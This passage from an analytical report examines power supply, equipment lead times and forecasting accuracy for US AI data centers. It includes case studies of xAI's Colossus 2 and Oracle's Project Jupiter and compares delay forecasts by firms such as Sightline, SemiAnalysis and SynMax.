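Estimates of how much of the same queue gets built range from a third of Texas's record peak demand in the low case to well over the peak in the high case. Four-fifths of that difference comes from the first two rows, where the rates are least certain and an application costs least. Projects under construction account for only 1 GW of the difference.

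If the 64 GW that arrived between April and August were all new requests, the queue's raw total would rise by 16%, but expected capacity at the middle rate would rise by only 3.2 GW, or less than 6%. If instead 20 GW of existing requests moved straight to signed agreements, expected capacity would rise by 9 GW, nearly three times as much, but the queue's raw total would not change.

The rates for data centers could easily differ from those for power plants. A wind farm may lose its tax credit or fail to find a buyer for its power, while a large cloud company has plenty of money and its own use for the site. But data center developers also file duplicate requests across many states. Until someone tracks a group of large users from request to energization, there's no good way to choose between the columns.

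### Which entries to count

Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* reported that developers had given nearly 600 GW of queued power projects a 2026 start date, but only 95 GW was under construction. S&P Global (2026) reported that 16 GW had entered service by the end of April and that another 62 GW was under construction and due by the end of the year. Its analyst considered a total of more than 70 GW credible. If that is right, the developers' dates overstated the year's additions about eightfold, while Enverus' construction figure overstated them by roughly a third at most.

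Signed interconnection agreements are a less reliable sign of new capacity than construction, but they come earlier. If the past record for power plants holds, about half the capacity with signed agreements will be built, typically around three years after signing. For gas, the 2026 edition of *Queued Up* lists 253 GW in the queue, of which 18%, or about 46 GW, has a draft or signed agreement. A gas project with both an agreement and a turbine on order is a much stronger candidate to be built than one with either alone, because new turbine customers are being offered delivery in 2031 or later.

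Deposits are informative when they are large and hard to get back, but even then they don't guarantee completion. Among the projects that withdrew in 2024 and whose stage Rand and colleagues could identify, more than a third had reached the final study or an interconnection agreement, when leaving is expensive. Some of those withdrawals may not be cancellations, since a developer can leave the queue and generate its own power.

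For a data center, the most useful entry is an energization date backed by a signed agreement, along with the power the site may draw each year. A campus with an agreement for 1 GW might receive only 200 MW at first, so using the 1 GW figure would overstate its early compute fivefold. Energization dates can also slip for political reasons. During the Texas audit, ERCOT paused the energization of large data centers and cryptocurrency sites, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), so even a finished building with its equipment installed could have had to wait for power.

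The largest training runs depend on a few sites. A 5 GW campus, several times larger than any operating today, would make up about 1% of the August total in Texas. A forecast of frontier training compute therefore depends far more on whether that campus has an interconnection agreement, a connection date and a substation under construction than on whether the other 469 GW gets built.

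## How far can developers get round the shortages?

A long lead time limits compute only when a developer can neither replace the item nor move up the queue for it. Most sites have several possible routes to power, and each route takes as long as its slowest part:

time to first power = the shortest, over all routes, of (the longest wait on that route)

Suppose a grid connection takes 54 months and the main transformer takes 30. If both proceed in parallel, the site can start after 54 months. If the developer can instead install gas turbines in 24 months while getting an air permit in 12, the site can start 30 months sooner. But if the turbines also need a gas pipeline that takes 45 months, generating power on site saves only nine months.

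### The case for and against a power limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls electricity supply the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. The country has added 172 GW of rated generating capacity since 2010, but much of it is wind and solar, which grid operators can't fully count on at peak demand. After adjusting for that, CSIS finds that usable capacity has stagnated and may have fallen, and that the country has effectively none to spare. Data centers in Northern Virginia wait up to seven years for power, and the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity for the chips they already own.

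Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power shortages will probably add months, not years, to construction times. It says US power supply stayed flat for decades because demand did. If demand had outgrown what the country could build, real electricity prices should have risen, but they barely did.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since power can be the scarcest input and still delay most sites by only a few months. The wait in Virginia matters less for training than for other uses, because training sites don't have to be near users. CSIS notes that their developers are already moving to states with faster connections.

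Epoch AI's main argument is that developers could afford much more expensive power, because chips cost roughly ten times as much as power at current frontier sites. If power costs 1 unit and chips cost 10, tripling the price of power raises the total from 11 to 13, or 18%. The percentage is smaller once the cost of buildings is included. But paying more helps only if someone has power or equipment to sell. AI developers can outbid other buyers immediately, while manufacturers have to expand their factories before they can supply extra turbines.

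### Adding up the gigawatts

Epoch AI assumes that US AI will need 100 GW by 2030, which it considers aggressive, and concludes that the country can probably supply that much power. The table compares Epoch's estimates with stricter ones.

| Source of power | Epoch AI's estimate to 2030 | Stricter estimate | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | over 200 GW worldwide | 32–64 GW | US buyers get 20–40%, and 80% of that is dependable at peak |
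| Solar | 40 GW, from 200 GW of panels | 26 GW | PJM counts only 13% of solar's rated capacity |
| Flexible demand | 76–126 GW | up to 50 GW | later modeling, described below |

Epoch AI raises the problems with gas but doesn't use them to estimate a US total. The 20% to 40% figure is the share of revenue that the three big turbine makers earned in the United States, so it only roughly indicates where their turbines will go. The 200 GW figure may also be too high. It relies on Siemens Energy's plan for 22 GW of annual capacity from 2025 to 2027, but the company expected to deliver only 15 to 16 GW in its 2026 fiscal year.

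On the stricter estimates, new gas and solar provide 58 to 90 GW, and flexible demand raises the total to at most 140 GW. AI won't get all of it, because other users' demand is growing too and, according to CSIS, utilities must replace retiring plants before they serve new customers. To reach the roughly 50 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI expect for US AI in 2030, data centers would need between a third and half of the total. Without flexible demand, they would need 56% to 86% of the new gas and solar. These shares are a little too high because some of the 50 GW is already running, but the optimistic case still depends heavily on flexible demand.

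### Cutting demand at peak hours

Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand peaks. A data center that stops drawing grid power in those hours can use the spare capacity during the rest of the year. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 22 grid areas could together add 76 GW of constant load without pushing demand in any of them above its past seasonal peak, if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly energy. Those users would have to cut back for about 85 hours a year, for an average of 1.7 hours at a time. In nearly 90% of those hours, they could keep at least half their power.

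Norris and colleagues left out transmission limits and how fast power plants can change their output, and they warned against treating the result as an accurate estimate of what grids could connect. They also said it might be too low, for reasons such as the reserves that planners keep above the past peak. For a frontier site, the regional figures matter more than the national one. The Texas grid had room for 6.5 GW at the 0.25% limit, so a single 5 GW campus would use about three-quarters of it.

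*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, November 2026), by a team led by EPRI, tests the idea with an hourly model of the US power system. It holds power plants and batteries at 2024 levels, adds constant new load across 16 regions, and lets the model place that load wherever it would need the smallest cuts.

| New load | Share of yearly energy cut | Average hours with cuts | Regions that need a cut of over 90% in some hour |
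|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | under 0.1% | 2 | 7 of 16 |
| 50 GW | under 0.1% | 16 | 14 of 16 |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 15 of 16 |
| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 | 15 of 16 |

Norris and colleagues found that the energy lost is small. In the worst hours, though, nearly all of the new load in most regions has to leave the grid. The one field demonstration that Johnson and colleagues cite cut a data center's power by 25% for three hours.

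A site can cover a full cut with its own generators, but then the data center buys the equipment rather than the utility, and it may compete for the same scarce supply. This matters less for sites that would buy backup diesel generators anyway, if their air permits allow the extra running hours. A training run can also pause during the cut. Sixteen hours is 0.2% of a year, and large runs already have to stop and restart when chips fail.

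Location is harder to get round. EPRI expects data centers to add 49 GW of peak load between 2024 and 2030. Under announced plans, about 13 GW of that would be in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, but in the model less than 4 GW would be there. Without new power plants, data centers in that region would have to cut their power use for more than 550 hours a year.

An industry alliance whose founders include Google and NVIDIA says flexible operation could make room for roughly 100 GW. Johnson and colleagues consider about half of that practical, and they describe even their own figures as upper bounds, partly because their model ignores bottlenecks within regions. However, they also assume that every region's 2024 reserves were only just sufficient, which lowers their estimate for any region that had capacity to spare.

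Data centers can also move computing work to other hours or places. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) modeled three data centers on a standard test power network. Delaying batch jobs let the network support 21% more data center capacity, sending user requests to other sites added 5%, and doing both added 34%. These gains come from rescheduling or moving many small jobs. A training run that fills a whole site can pause, but its developer can't easily send part of it elsewhere for an hour.

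### Generating power on site

According to Epoch AI, large combined-cycle gas plants take 36 to 48 months from order to operation, and longer for buyers only now joining the queue for heavy turbines. Smaller simple-cycle turbines derived from jet engines take 18 to 24 months. They cost over 50% more in a handful of examples, and they use more fuel to generate the same amount of electricity.

A developer can run a site on small turbines until the grid connection is ready. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) proposes powering the first buildings with gas turbines or engines, together with batteries, after about 24 months. The main transformer and high-voltage breaker follow at about 36 months, and the grid connection at 48 to 60. The first stage uses open-air breakers instead of enclosed switchgear because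 the breakers arrive sooner. The plan doesn't shorten the wait for the grid, but it lets the site compute for two or three years before the connection is made. Some of the turbines are then kept as backup.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit far less of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog, which makes an air permit easier to get, but they still need a gas supply.

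Solar panels with batteries need neither gas nor a grid connection, and a developer could build an off-grid site in about two years. Land is the main limit for the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometers, and it counts only a fifth of their rated capacity as usable. A data center that needs 1 GW around the clock would therefore need about 150 square kilometers, two and a half times the area of Manhattan, and a 5 GW campus would need about 750 square kilometers. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by solar.

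### What a year of waiting costs

Off-grid solar is expensive, but waiting for another source of power can cost more. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to power a site with 100,000 H100 chips and a peak demand of about 131 MW, at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. The options are a grid connection, gas turbines with diesel backup, and two designs of solar with batteries, one using alternating current (AC) and the other using direct current (DC) throughout. The DC design avoids some equipment and losses, which cuts the cost of energy by an average of 18% compared with the AC design.

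For each option, they added the value of the computing that the developer loses during construction:

adjusted cost per kWh = (building costs + running costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

They discounted all of these amounts at 7% a year. They valued a chip-hour at $2.40, the market rent for an H100, and assumed that solar takes two years to build, gas four years, and a grid connection two and a half to five years depending on the state.

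At that rent, a year's delay costs 100,000 × 8,760 × $2.40, or $2.1 billion. The site uses roughly 900 million kilowatt-hours a year, so paying 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour adds about $90 million a year. Before discounting, a year's delay costs as much as paying that premium for about 23 years.

The table shows the share of locations where each option is cheapest after counting lost computing. Without that adjustment, the grid generally wins.

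| Cheapest option | Gas takes four years | Gas takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| DC solar with batteries | 85% | 56% |
| Gas turbines | almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 15% | 9% |

These results depend heavily on the value of a chip-hour. The $2.40 rent has to cover the cost of the chip, but a developer who sees a delay coming can buy the chips later or use them elsewhere, and then loses only the profit. At the median location, the grid becomes cheaper than DC solar once a chip-hour is worth less than $1.61. The grid is therefore cheaper in at least half of the locations if profit is less than about two-thirds of the rent. Newkirk and colleagues regard $2.40 as a likely floor, because a leading developer's own training runs may be worth much more to it than the rent. That is plausible for frontier developers but less so for others.

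The comparison has other weaknesses. The grid connection times come from the queue for power plants rather than the one for data centers. Some of the protective equipment for DC sites isn't on the market yet, so the winning design may take longer than two years. A conventional AC version would avoid that problem but cost 33 cents per kilowatt-hour in West Texas instead of 27. The gas option is a newly built plant, so the comparison leaves out rented turbines. The study is good evidence that developers should pay a lot for speed, but weaker evidence that solar is the best way to get it.

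### Getting equipment sooner

The main cost of reserving equipment early is tying up money. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems commonly prepay 10% to 15% to hold a place in the queue. Electrical equipment makes up less than a tenth of a data center's cost, so if the same terms applied, a 15% deposit on it would be under 1.5% of the data center's total cost. But prepayment mostly changes who gets the equipment first, so it helps frontier developers more than it helps the country as a whole.

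Chinese manufacturers add to supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that US companies increasingly buy from them, directly or through brokers, and think xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan. Few buyers admit to these purchases, so their scale is hard to judge, and new tariffs or security rules could end them quickly.

Prefabrication moves work from the construction site to a factory, which saves scarce skilled labor. In New Jersey, DataOne used it to build a data center for the cloud company Nebius and aimed to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. The shell went up quickly, but fitting the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry.

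None of these methods helps much if a small part is in short supply everywhere. For example, Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted lead times of three to five years for the bushings on tap changers made by Reinhausen.

### Training across several sites

Instead of one 5 GW campus, a developer can build five 1 GW sites and train a single model across them. In the simplest version, each site holds a copy of the model and works on different data, then the sites exchange and average the changes they have calculated. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes about 1.6 seconds to send over a 10-terabit-per-second link. This delay is small if each training step takes much longer. If not, the sites can exchange updates less often, but the model may then learn less from the same amount of computing.

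In Epoch AI's 2024 study, spreading a training run across several US sites instead of one campus raised the upper limit on its power ninefold. This helps with local power shortages, because no single utility has to supply 5 GW and the developer can use spare capacity in several regions. But splitting a run doesn't ease a national shortage of transformers, because five sites need at least as much turbine and transformer capacity as one campus of the same total size.

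### Colossus 2 and Project Jupiter

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has used on-site power faster than anyone else. It ran its first Memphis data center on rented gas generators, at a far higher unit cost than a large power plant, CSIS reports. For its second, Colossus 2, it put trailer-mounted turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The site had at least 27 turbines by April 2026, with a capacity of at least 495 MW, according to a lawsuit described by Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. By July, state regulators counted 69, and capacity had reached about 1,775 MW, reports Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Two months later Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center by power.

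That speed depended on an exemption from air permits. Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines qualified because they were mobile and each would stay for less than 12 months. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and allowed a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights group, to continue. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

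If each of the 69 turbines counted as one violation, the penalties would reach $8.6 million a day. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, Colossus 2, with 946 MW of IT power, would earn at least $26 million a day. Fines on this scale probably wouldn't deter a developer in a hurry, but a court order to switch off the turbines would be far more serious. Other developers can no longer count on the exemption.

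Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure also planned to generate their own power for Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that is part of OpenAI's Stargate program. The campus was publicly scheduled to be operating by the end of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed its delays through public filings.

In November 2025 the project applied for air permits for two gas plants. Each would emit nitrogen oxides at just under the 250 tons a year at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the officials ordered a hearing and postponed their decision to July. The project hadn't secured all its turbines either. One application listed two models, "depending on availability for purchase."

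In April Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which it expected to emit only about 37 tons a year. That eased the permit problem, but the fuel cells needed the same new gas pipeline. New Mexico's land office had refused in March to let the pipeline cross state land, and in April FERC's staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved it. The pipeline company missed the May deadline to resolve the objection, so FERC began a full review. The company then said under oath that it had no workable alternative route.

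SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029. If that is right, a well-funded project will start at least two years behind its public schedule, a much longer delay than Epoch AI expects to be typical. Oracle may still be able to put the chips in other buildings, and large developers hold land in several places partly for this reason, so the loss of compute could be smaller than the site's delay suggests.

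Each workaround at Project Jupiter led to another obstacle. Generating power on site avoided the grid queue but required air permits. Switching to fuel cells made the permits easier to get but left the project waiting for a pipeline. The pipeline filings were a better warning sign than turbine deliveries, since a forecaster who watched only the deliveries would have expected the switch to speed the project up. The land office refused access for the pipeline almost three months before Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery to customers in the first half of 2027.

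## How accurate have forecasts based on power and construction data been?

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that computers and the internet could plausibly use half of US electricity within a decade. They relied on a report Mills had written for a group backed by the coal industry, which estimated that the internet already used 8% of US electricity and computers of all kinds 13%. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab compared this with measurements of real equipment and found that Mills had overstated the internet's use about eightfold. Office and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity, or 3% including electronics factories and telecommunications.

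Much of the error was in the starting point, because Mills had assumed that a PC and its peripherals drew about 1,000 watts, several times what Koomey's group measured. To reach half of the grid's current output, computers' electricity use needed to grow less than fourfold from 13%, but almost 17-fold from 3%. Forecasters of AI power have a better starting point, because they know the rated power of the chips and can see a site's cooling equipment in satellite images.

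In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) gives 2020 as the target year for the 1999 claim and says data centers used 4.5% of US electricity in 2024. Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency, also blames such claims for hundreds of unneeded power plants. That probably overstates their influence, since the turbine boom around 2000 had more to do with newly opened power markets.

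In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that data centers' electricity use would nearly double in five years. Koomey later estimated that it had grown by only about 36% between 2005 and 2010, as the recession cut server purchases and new software improved efficiency by letting one server do the work of several. Growth later sped up, and Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers' use tripled between 2014 and 2023.

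### Utilities' errors changed direction

Utilities overestimated demand for decades. In 1974 they expected US peak demand to grow by more than 7% a year, which would have roughly doubled it in ten years, but it rose by about 30%. RMI compared forecasts from 2006 to 2015 with actual demand and found an average overestimate of about one percentage point for each year ahead, so a ten-year forecast would have been about 10% too high. Regulated utilities have reasons to overestimate, because they earn a return on what they build and a blackout is worse for them than spare capacity.

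By 2022 planners were probably forecasting too little growth. The consultancy Grid Strategies found that their forecasts that year were for US peak demand to grow by 23 GW, or 2.6%, over five years. Two years later, its figure for five-year growth was 128 GW. US electricity consumption fell in 2023, according to Lovins, but rose 2% in 2024 alone. The 2024 rise is only indirect evidence that the 2022 forecasts were too low, because consumption and peak demand can grow at different rates, and it is not evidence that the 128 GW figure is right.

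In May 2025, Lovins thought data centers could plausibly account for about a quarter of US growth in electricity use this decade, while many forecasts put the share at half to three-quarters. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) projects that data centers will rise from 4.1% of US summer peak demand in 2025 to 5.3% in 2026 and 8.5% in 2027. If total demand did not change, the 2026 increase alone would equal over 1% of the peak, about twice the yearly growth that planners in 2022 expected from all users.

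Forecasts of data center capacity have been rising too. *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast*, a post on a CFA UK forum, reports that the research firm BloombergNEF now expects 118 GW in the United States in 2030, 52% more than it did in December 2025. BloombergNEF's *Six things to know about BNEF's new US data center capacity outlook* gives 101 GW of growth in the announced pipeline as the largest reason for the increase. If the new announcements account for the whole increase of about 40 GW, BloombergNEF expects about two-fifths of the capacity in them to open by 2030. The forecast is unstable, but the revision doesn't show which version is closer to the truth.

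### The prediction that up to half of 2026 would slip

Several firms' forecasts for 2026 offer a better test because they can soon be compared with what opened. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate reported on 777 data centers of more than 50 MW announced worldwide since 2024. About 140 of them, with a combined capacity of at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that capacity was under construction, and roughly 11 GW had not progressed beyond the announcement. Sightline predicted that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would not open that year.

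That still leaves 8 to 11 GW, so Sightline was forecasting a record year. Nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, and Olivia Wang, who co-wrote the report, told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat that.

The forecast was optimistic given Sightline's own construction data. Only 5 GW was under construction, so meeting the forecast would take another 3 to 6 GW from sites where Sightline saw no building work in February. Because Sightline estimates that construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, either developers would have to build much faster than usual, or Sightline had missed work already under way.

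Sightline based its prediction partly on 2025, when 26% of the expected capacity was late. Latitude Media reports instead that 26% of the 110 projects were late. Both figures can be right only if the late projects were of average size. Wang expected 2026 to be worse, because developers had planned the 2025 projects before the current shortages of labor and equipment. Delays were most common among smaller and newer developers.

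On April 1 Bloomberg linked the expected delays to electrical equipment. Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* summarizes Bloomberg's argument that US sites were short of transformers, switchgear and batteries, and depended on China for many of them. Sightline had also blamed equipment, along with power constraints and local opposition. Without a breakdown of the delays by cause, a late project isn't evidence of a transformer shortage.

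Tom's Hardware then ran a headline saying that half of planned US data centers "have been delayed or canceled". The delays were Sightline's prediction for the end of the year, which was still nine months away, and Sightline had counted only nine cancellations. That count may be too low, though. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports Wang's view that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

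In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated February's figures of 777 projects, 16 GW and 5 GW. It attributes them to Currence, which ESG Today's *Climate Tech Funding Surges on Data Center Demand for Power* confirms is Sightline's new name. The July article contains no new count of openings, so it is not a midyear confirmation of the forecast.

### Why SemiAnalysis barely changed its forecast

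In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that the SemiAnalysis forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed over six months by only about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for sites that they and others lease.

Most of the disagreement comes from which projects each firm counts. Suppose two firms correctly expect developers to open 10 GW this year. Developers have 12 GW at an advanced stage and have announced another 8 GW that exists only in press releases. A firm that counts every announcement will report that half of the planned 20 GW won't open this year, while a firm that counts only advanced projects will report that a sixth of the planned 12 GW won't.

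Sightline lists only projects announced since 2024, which Knuhtsen and colleagues think overrepresents large, speculative campuses by inexperienced developers. SemiAnalysis considers a project reasonably safe once it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and permits. It forecasts that most projects that don't meet this standard will open in 2028 or later, so it doesn't count them as late if they aren't open in 2026. Trackers can also overstate how much capacity is due in a given year. Some public ones list all 1.2 GW of CloudBurst's announced campus in San Marcos, Texas, for 2026, although the developer planned to open only 50 MW that year.

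The two firms also disagree about how much capacity is being built. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They compare Sightline's 5 GW with a US total of about 12 GW, although the 5 GW is a worldwide figure. Both comparisons suggest that Sightline missed a lot of construction, which would also explain why it expected more capacity to open than it had found under construction.

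Small revisions don't necessarily mean a forecast is accurate. A firm that never updated its numbers would have revisions of 0%, and a small net revision can hide large offsetting changes at individual sites. As evidence of accuracy, Knuhtsen and colleagues cite their forecast that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. In June, that forecast could be compared only with the company's own guidance, which it matched. Their warning about delays at sites Core Scientific was building for CoreWeave is better evidence, because those delays occurred.

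Looking only at whether construction has started can also mislead. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 90% of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction, according to the data firm GlobalData. Knuhtsen and colleagues say a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so most projects announced in 2025 would be at an early stage even if all were on schedule.

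### Who counts the delays, and what they sell

Other firms published figures close to Sightline's. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* says the Financial Times reported in April that almost 40% of US data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, based on data from SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* adds that SynMax expected delays of more than three months and that the companies denied them. Later that month Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) announced a study with the financial services firm Marex.

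These figures measure different things, and nearly every firm involved sells data or trades in the markets it describes, so they provide less independent confirmation than they appear to.

| Source | Finding | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 30–50% of 2026 capacity will miss the year | sells data to utilities, energy companies and investors |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | forecast for the end of 2026 revised by 1% to under 5% | SemiAnalysis sells the forecast they defend |
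| SynMax | about 40% of projects at risk of being over three months late | sells its satellite tracking service, Vulcan |
| Oxford Smith School | 35–50% of planned AI data centers behind schedule | Marex, which funded the research, is a commodity broker |
| Goldman Sachs | about 60% of capacity due within a year will open on time | trades commodities and finances companies |

SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* openly used the newspaper's story to advertise that paying customers already had the information. SynMax sells warnings of delays, so it benefits when delays make news. SemiAnalysis benefits when clients believe that free estimates are worthless. Outsiders can't check most of the firms' numbers, though these incentives don't make the numbers wrong.

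The Oxford study also argues that prices of copper, transformers and electrical steel respond to the data centers that developers announce rather than the ones they deliver, which could lead to high prices and then a glut. If so, a rise in transformer prices may give forecasters no information beyond the announcements themselves. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that speculative projects never place equipment orders, so cancelling them removes nothing from manufacturers' backlogs. They are probably right about landowners with no money or customers, but well-funded developers sometimes reserve transformer slots before they have a specific project, so some speculative demand does enter the backlogs.

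### SynMax's test of its own forecasts

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* provides the most informative test so far. It compares a list of projects dated September 8, 2025 with what happened to them. The data firm IIR Energy expected the 168 projects on the list, totaling 11 GW, to open by June 30, 2026. Only 5.5 GW opened on time.

Even so, about 10 GW opened in total, because projects that IIR Energy added to its database after September contributed 5.3 GW. Adding the 5.5 GW from projects already listed gives 10.8 GW, so the "10 GW" is either rounded down or counted differently. SynMax also appears to have posted the results before June 30, so the count could miss some late openings.

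A forecaster who believed every date on the September list would have predicted 11 GW, which was 2% to 10% too high. Knowing exactly which of the listed projects would be late would have made the forecast of the total much worse if the forecaster still assumed that the list was complete. The prediction would have fallen to 5.5 GW, about half of what opened.

Few developers can finish a large data center in under ten months, so most of the missing 5.3 GW must already have been under construction when IIR Energy compiled the list. Sightline's list probably omits sites too, since Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of openings worldwide in 2025, while Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone.

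SynMax's forecasts helped identify which projects would be late. SynMax dates visible steps such as land clearing and the first structures, then uses past construction times to estimate the earliest, median and latest completion dates for each project. The table shows what happened to projects whose announced opening date was earlier than SynMax thought likely.

| Announced opening date | Projects | Capacity | Share of capacity that was late |
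|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 99% |
| Between its earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% |
| Before its median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 69% |

SynMax reports accuracy near 50% at the median date, but its table gives 66% of projects and 69% of capacity. These figures could be compatible, because a project due exactly on the median date should have an even chance of being late, while the last row also includes projects due much earlier, which should be late more often. It is harder to explain why the first two rows, which should add up to the third, contain only 51 of its 100 projects. SynMax limits each group to dates "within 90 days" of its forecast, which may account for the difference.

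About 5.2 GW of the list's 5.5 GW of late capacity was in the last row of the table. That leaves about 0.3 GW of late capacity among the other projects, less than a tenth of their 3.5 GW total. If these rounded figures are right, satellite images separated risky projects from safe ones very well.

SynMax forecasts when construction will finish, not when the power comes on. It argues that the two usually happen close together, and it has added thermal images from drones to detect running equipment. But a forecast based on construction could miss cases where a finished building has no grid connection, which is the failure that data on power supply should predict.

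### When do errors cancel?

In SynMax's test, the late projects on the list happened to be about as large in total as the projects missing from it, but this may not happen again. If lenders withdrew or a new shortage appeared, listed projects would be late and fewer unlisted ones would make up for them.

Independent delays cancel more reliably. Suppose a list has *N* projects of equal size, each with a probability *p* of opening on time, and the correlation between any two outcomes is *ρ*. The standard deviation of the share that opens on time, a measure of how far it typically strays from *p*, is:

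standard deviation = √[*p*(1 − *p*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)]

If each of the 168 projects has an even chance of opening on time and there is no correlation between them, the share that opens on time has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points and would be between 42% and 58% about 19 times in 20. With a correlation of only 0.1 between projects, that range widens to between 18% and 82%, and adding more projects hardly narrows it.

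A storm or a contractor dispute delays one site, while a national shortage of breakers can delay dozens. Equipment data should therefore be most useful for forecasting total capacity when they reveal a shared problem early. Local problems don't average out when forecasting the largest single site, so they matter as much as national ones.

### What has opened so far

The most recent public counts of openings stop at mid-2026. Goldman Sachs recorded 2.2 GW of new US capacity in the first quarter, about the same pace as in 2025, and forecast another 11.5 GW by the end of the year. That would take an average of 3.8 GW in each remaining quarter, over 70% more than in the first. At the first-quarter pace, the 2026 total would be 8.8 GW, a little above 2025.

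Goldman Sachs calls its total of 13.6 GW for 2026 "scheduled", but the figure appears to be a forecast that already allows for delays, because it almost exactly equals the first-quarter openings plus the 11.5 GW forecast for the rest of the year. If Goldman expects about 60% of scheduled capacity to open on time, the full schedule for the last three quarters was about 19 GW.

Goldman bases its allowance for delay on past projects. About 72% of the data centers due within four quarters opened on time, and the share fell for those due later. Because of current shortages, Goldman assumes that 60% of capacity due in the next year will open on time, and 50% over two years. It names supply chain and labor problems as the most common causes of delay but doesn't separate the two.

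SynMax's count of at least 10 GW covers a little under ten months, from September 2025 to June 2026. At the pace Goldman recorded for 2025 and early 2026, about 7 GW would have opened in that time. The two figures come from different databases, and openings may have sped up in the second quarter, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong.

Trackers disagree even more about how much capacity exists. *Mapped* (Sergent, 2026) cites the data firm Cleanview's count of 13.2 GW operating in the United States in August. Goldman estimates demand at 31 GW and assumes that data centers use 70% of their capacity, which implies about 44 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026) reports 10.9 GW in the main US markets at midyear, using data from a property broker that earns fees on data center leases. It also reports that only 1.4% of the space was vacant, so a lack of tenants is unlikely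 to explain the delays.

Because the firms' totals are so far apart, a forecaster should measure growth within one database rather than subtract one firm's total from another's. Evidence from this year so far doesn't refute either firm. Sightline may turn out to be right about its own list, and SemiAnalysis about the sites it considers real.

Longer forecasts are harder to test. In November Goldman said an additional 52 GW could come online in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). That is about six times what opened in 2025. Goldman has found that schedules become less reliable the further ahead they extend, so the exact number deserves little weight.

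### How much of a delay comes from equipment?

Knuhtsen and colleagues documented the prefabricated Nebius data center in New Jersey in enough detail to separate late equipment from other causes of delay. The table compares the schedule announced in March 2025 with their estimates from satellite images and the companies' statements.

| Date | Planned capacity | Capacity delivered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 25 MW | none |
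| September 2025 | 50 MW | none |
| October 2025 | not given | 25 MW |
| December 2025 | 100 MW | about 25 MW |
| January or February 2026 | not given | 50 MW |

The first 50 MW took six or seven months longer than the original four-month plan. An executive on the project blamed late suppliers for two of those months, and installation and testing accounted for most of the rest. In September the executive said the 50 MW building was about to be delivered, but satellite images showed enough chillers, the machines that cool the water, for only half of it. Workers were still installing the second set three months later.

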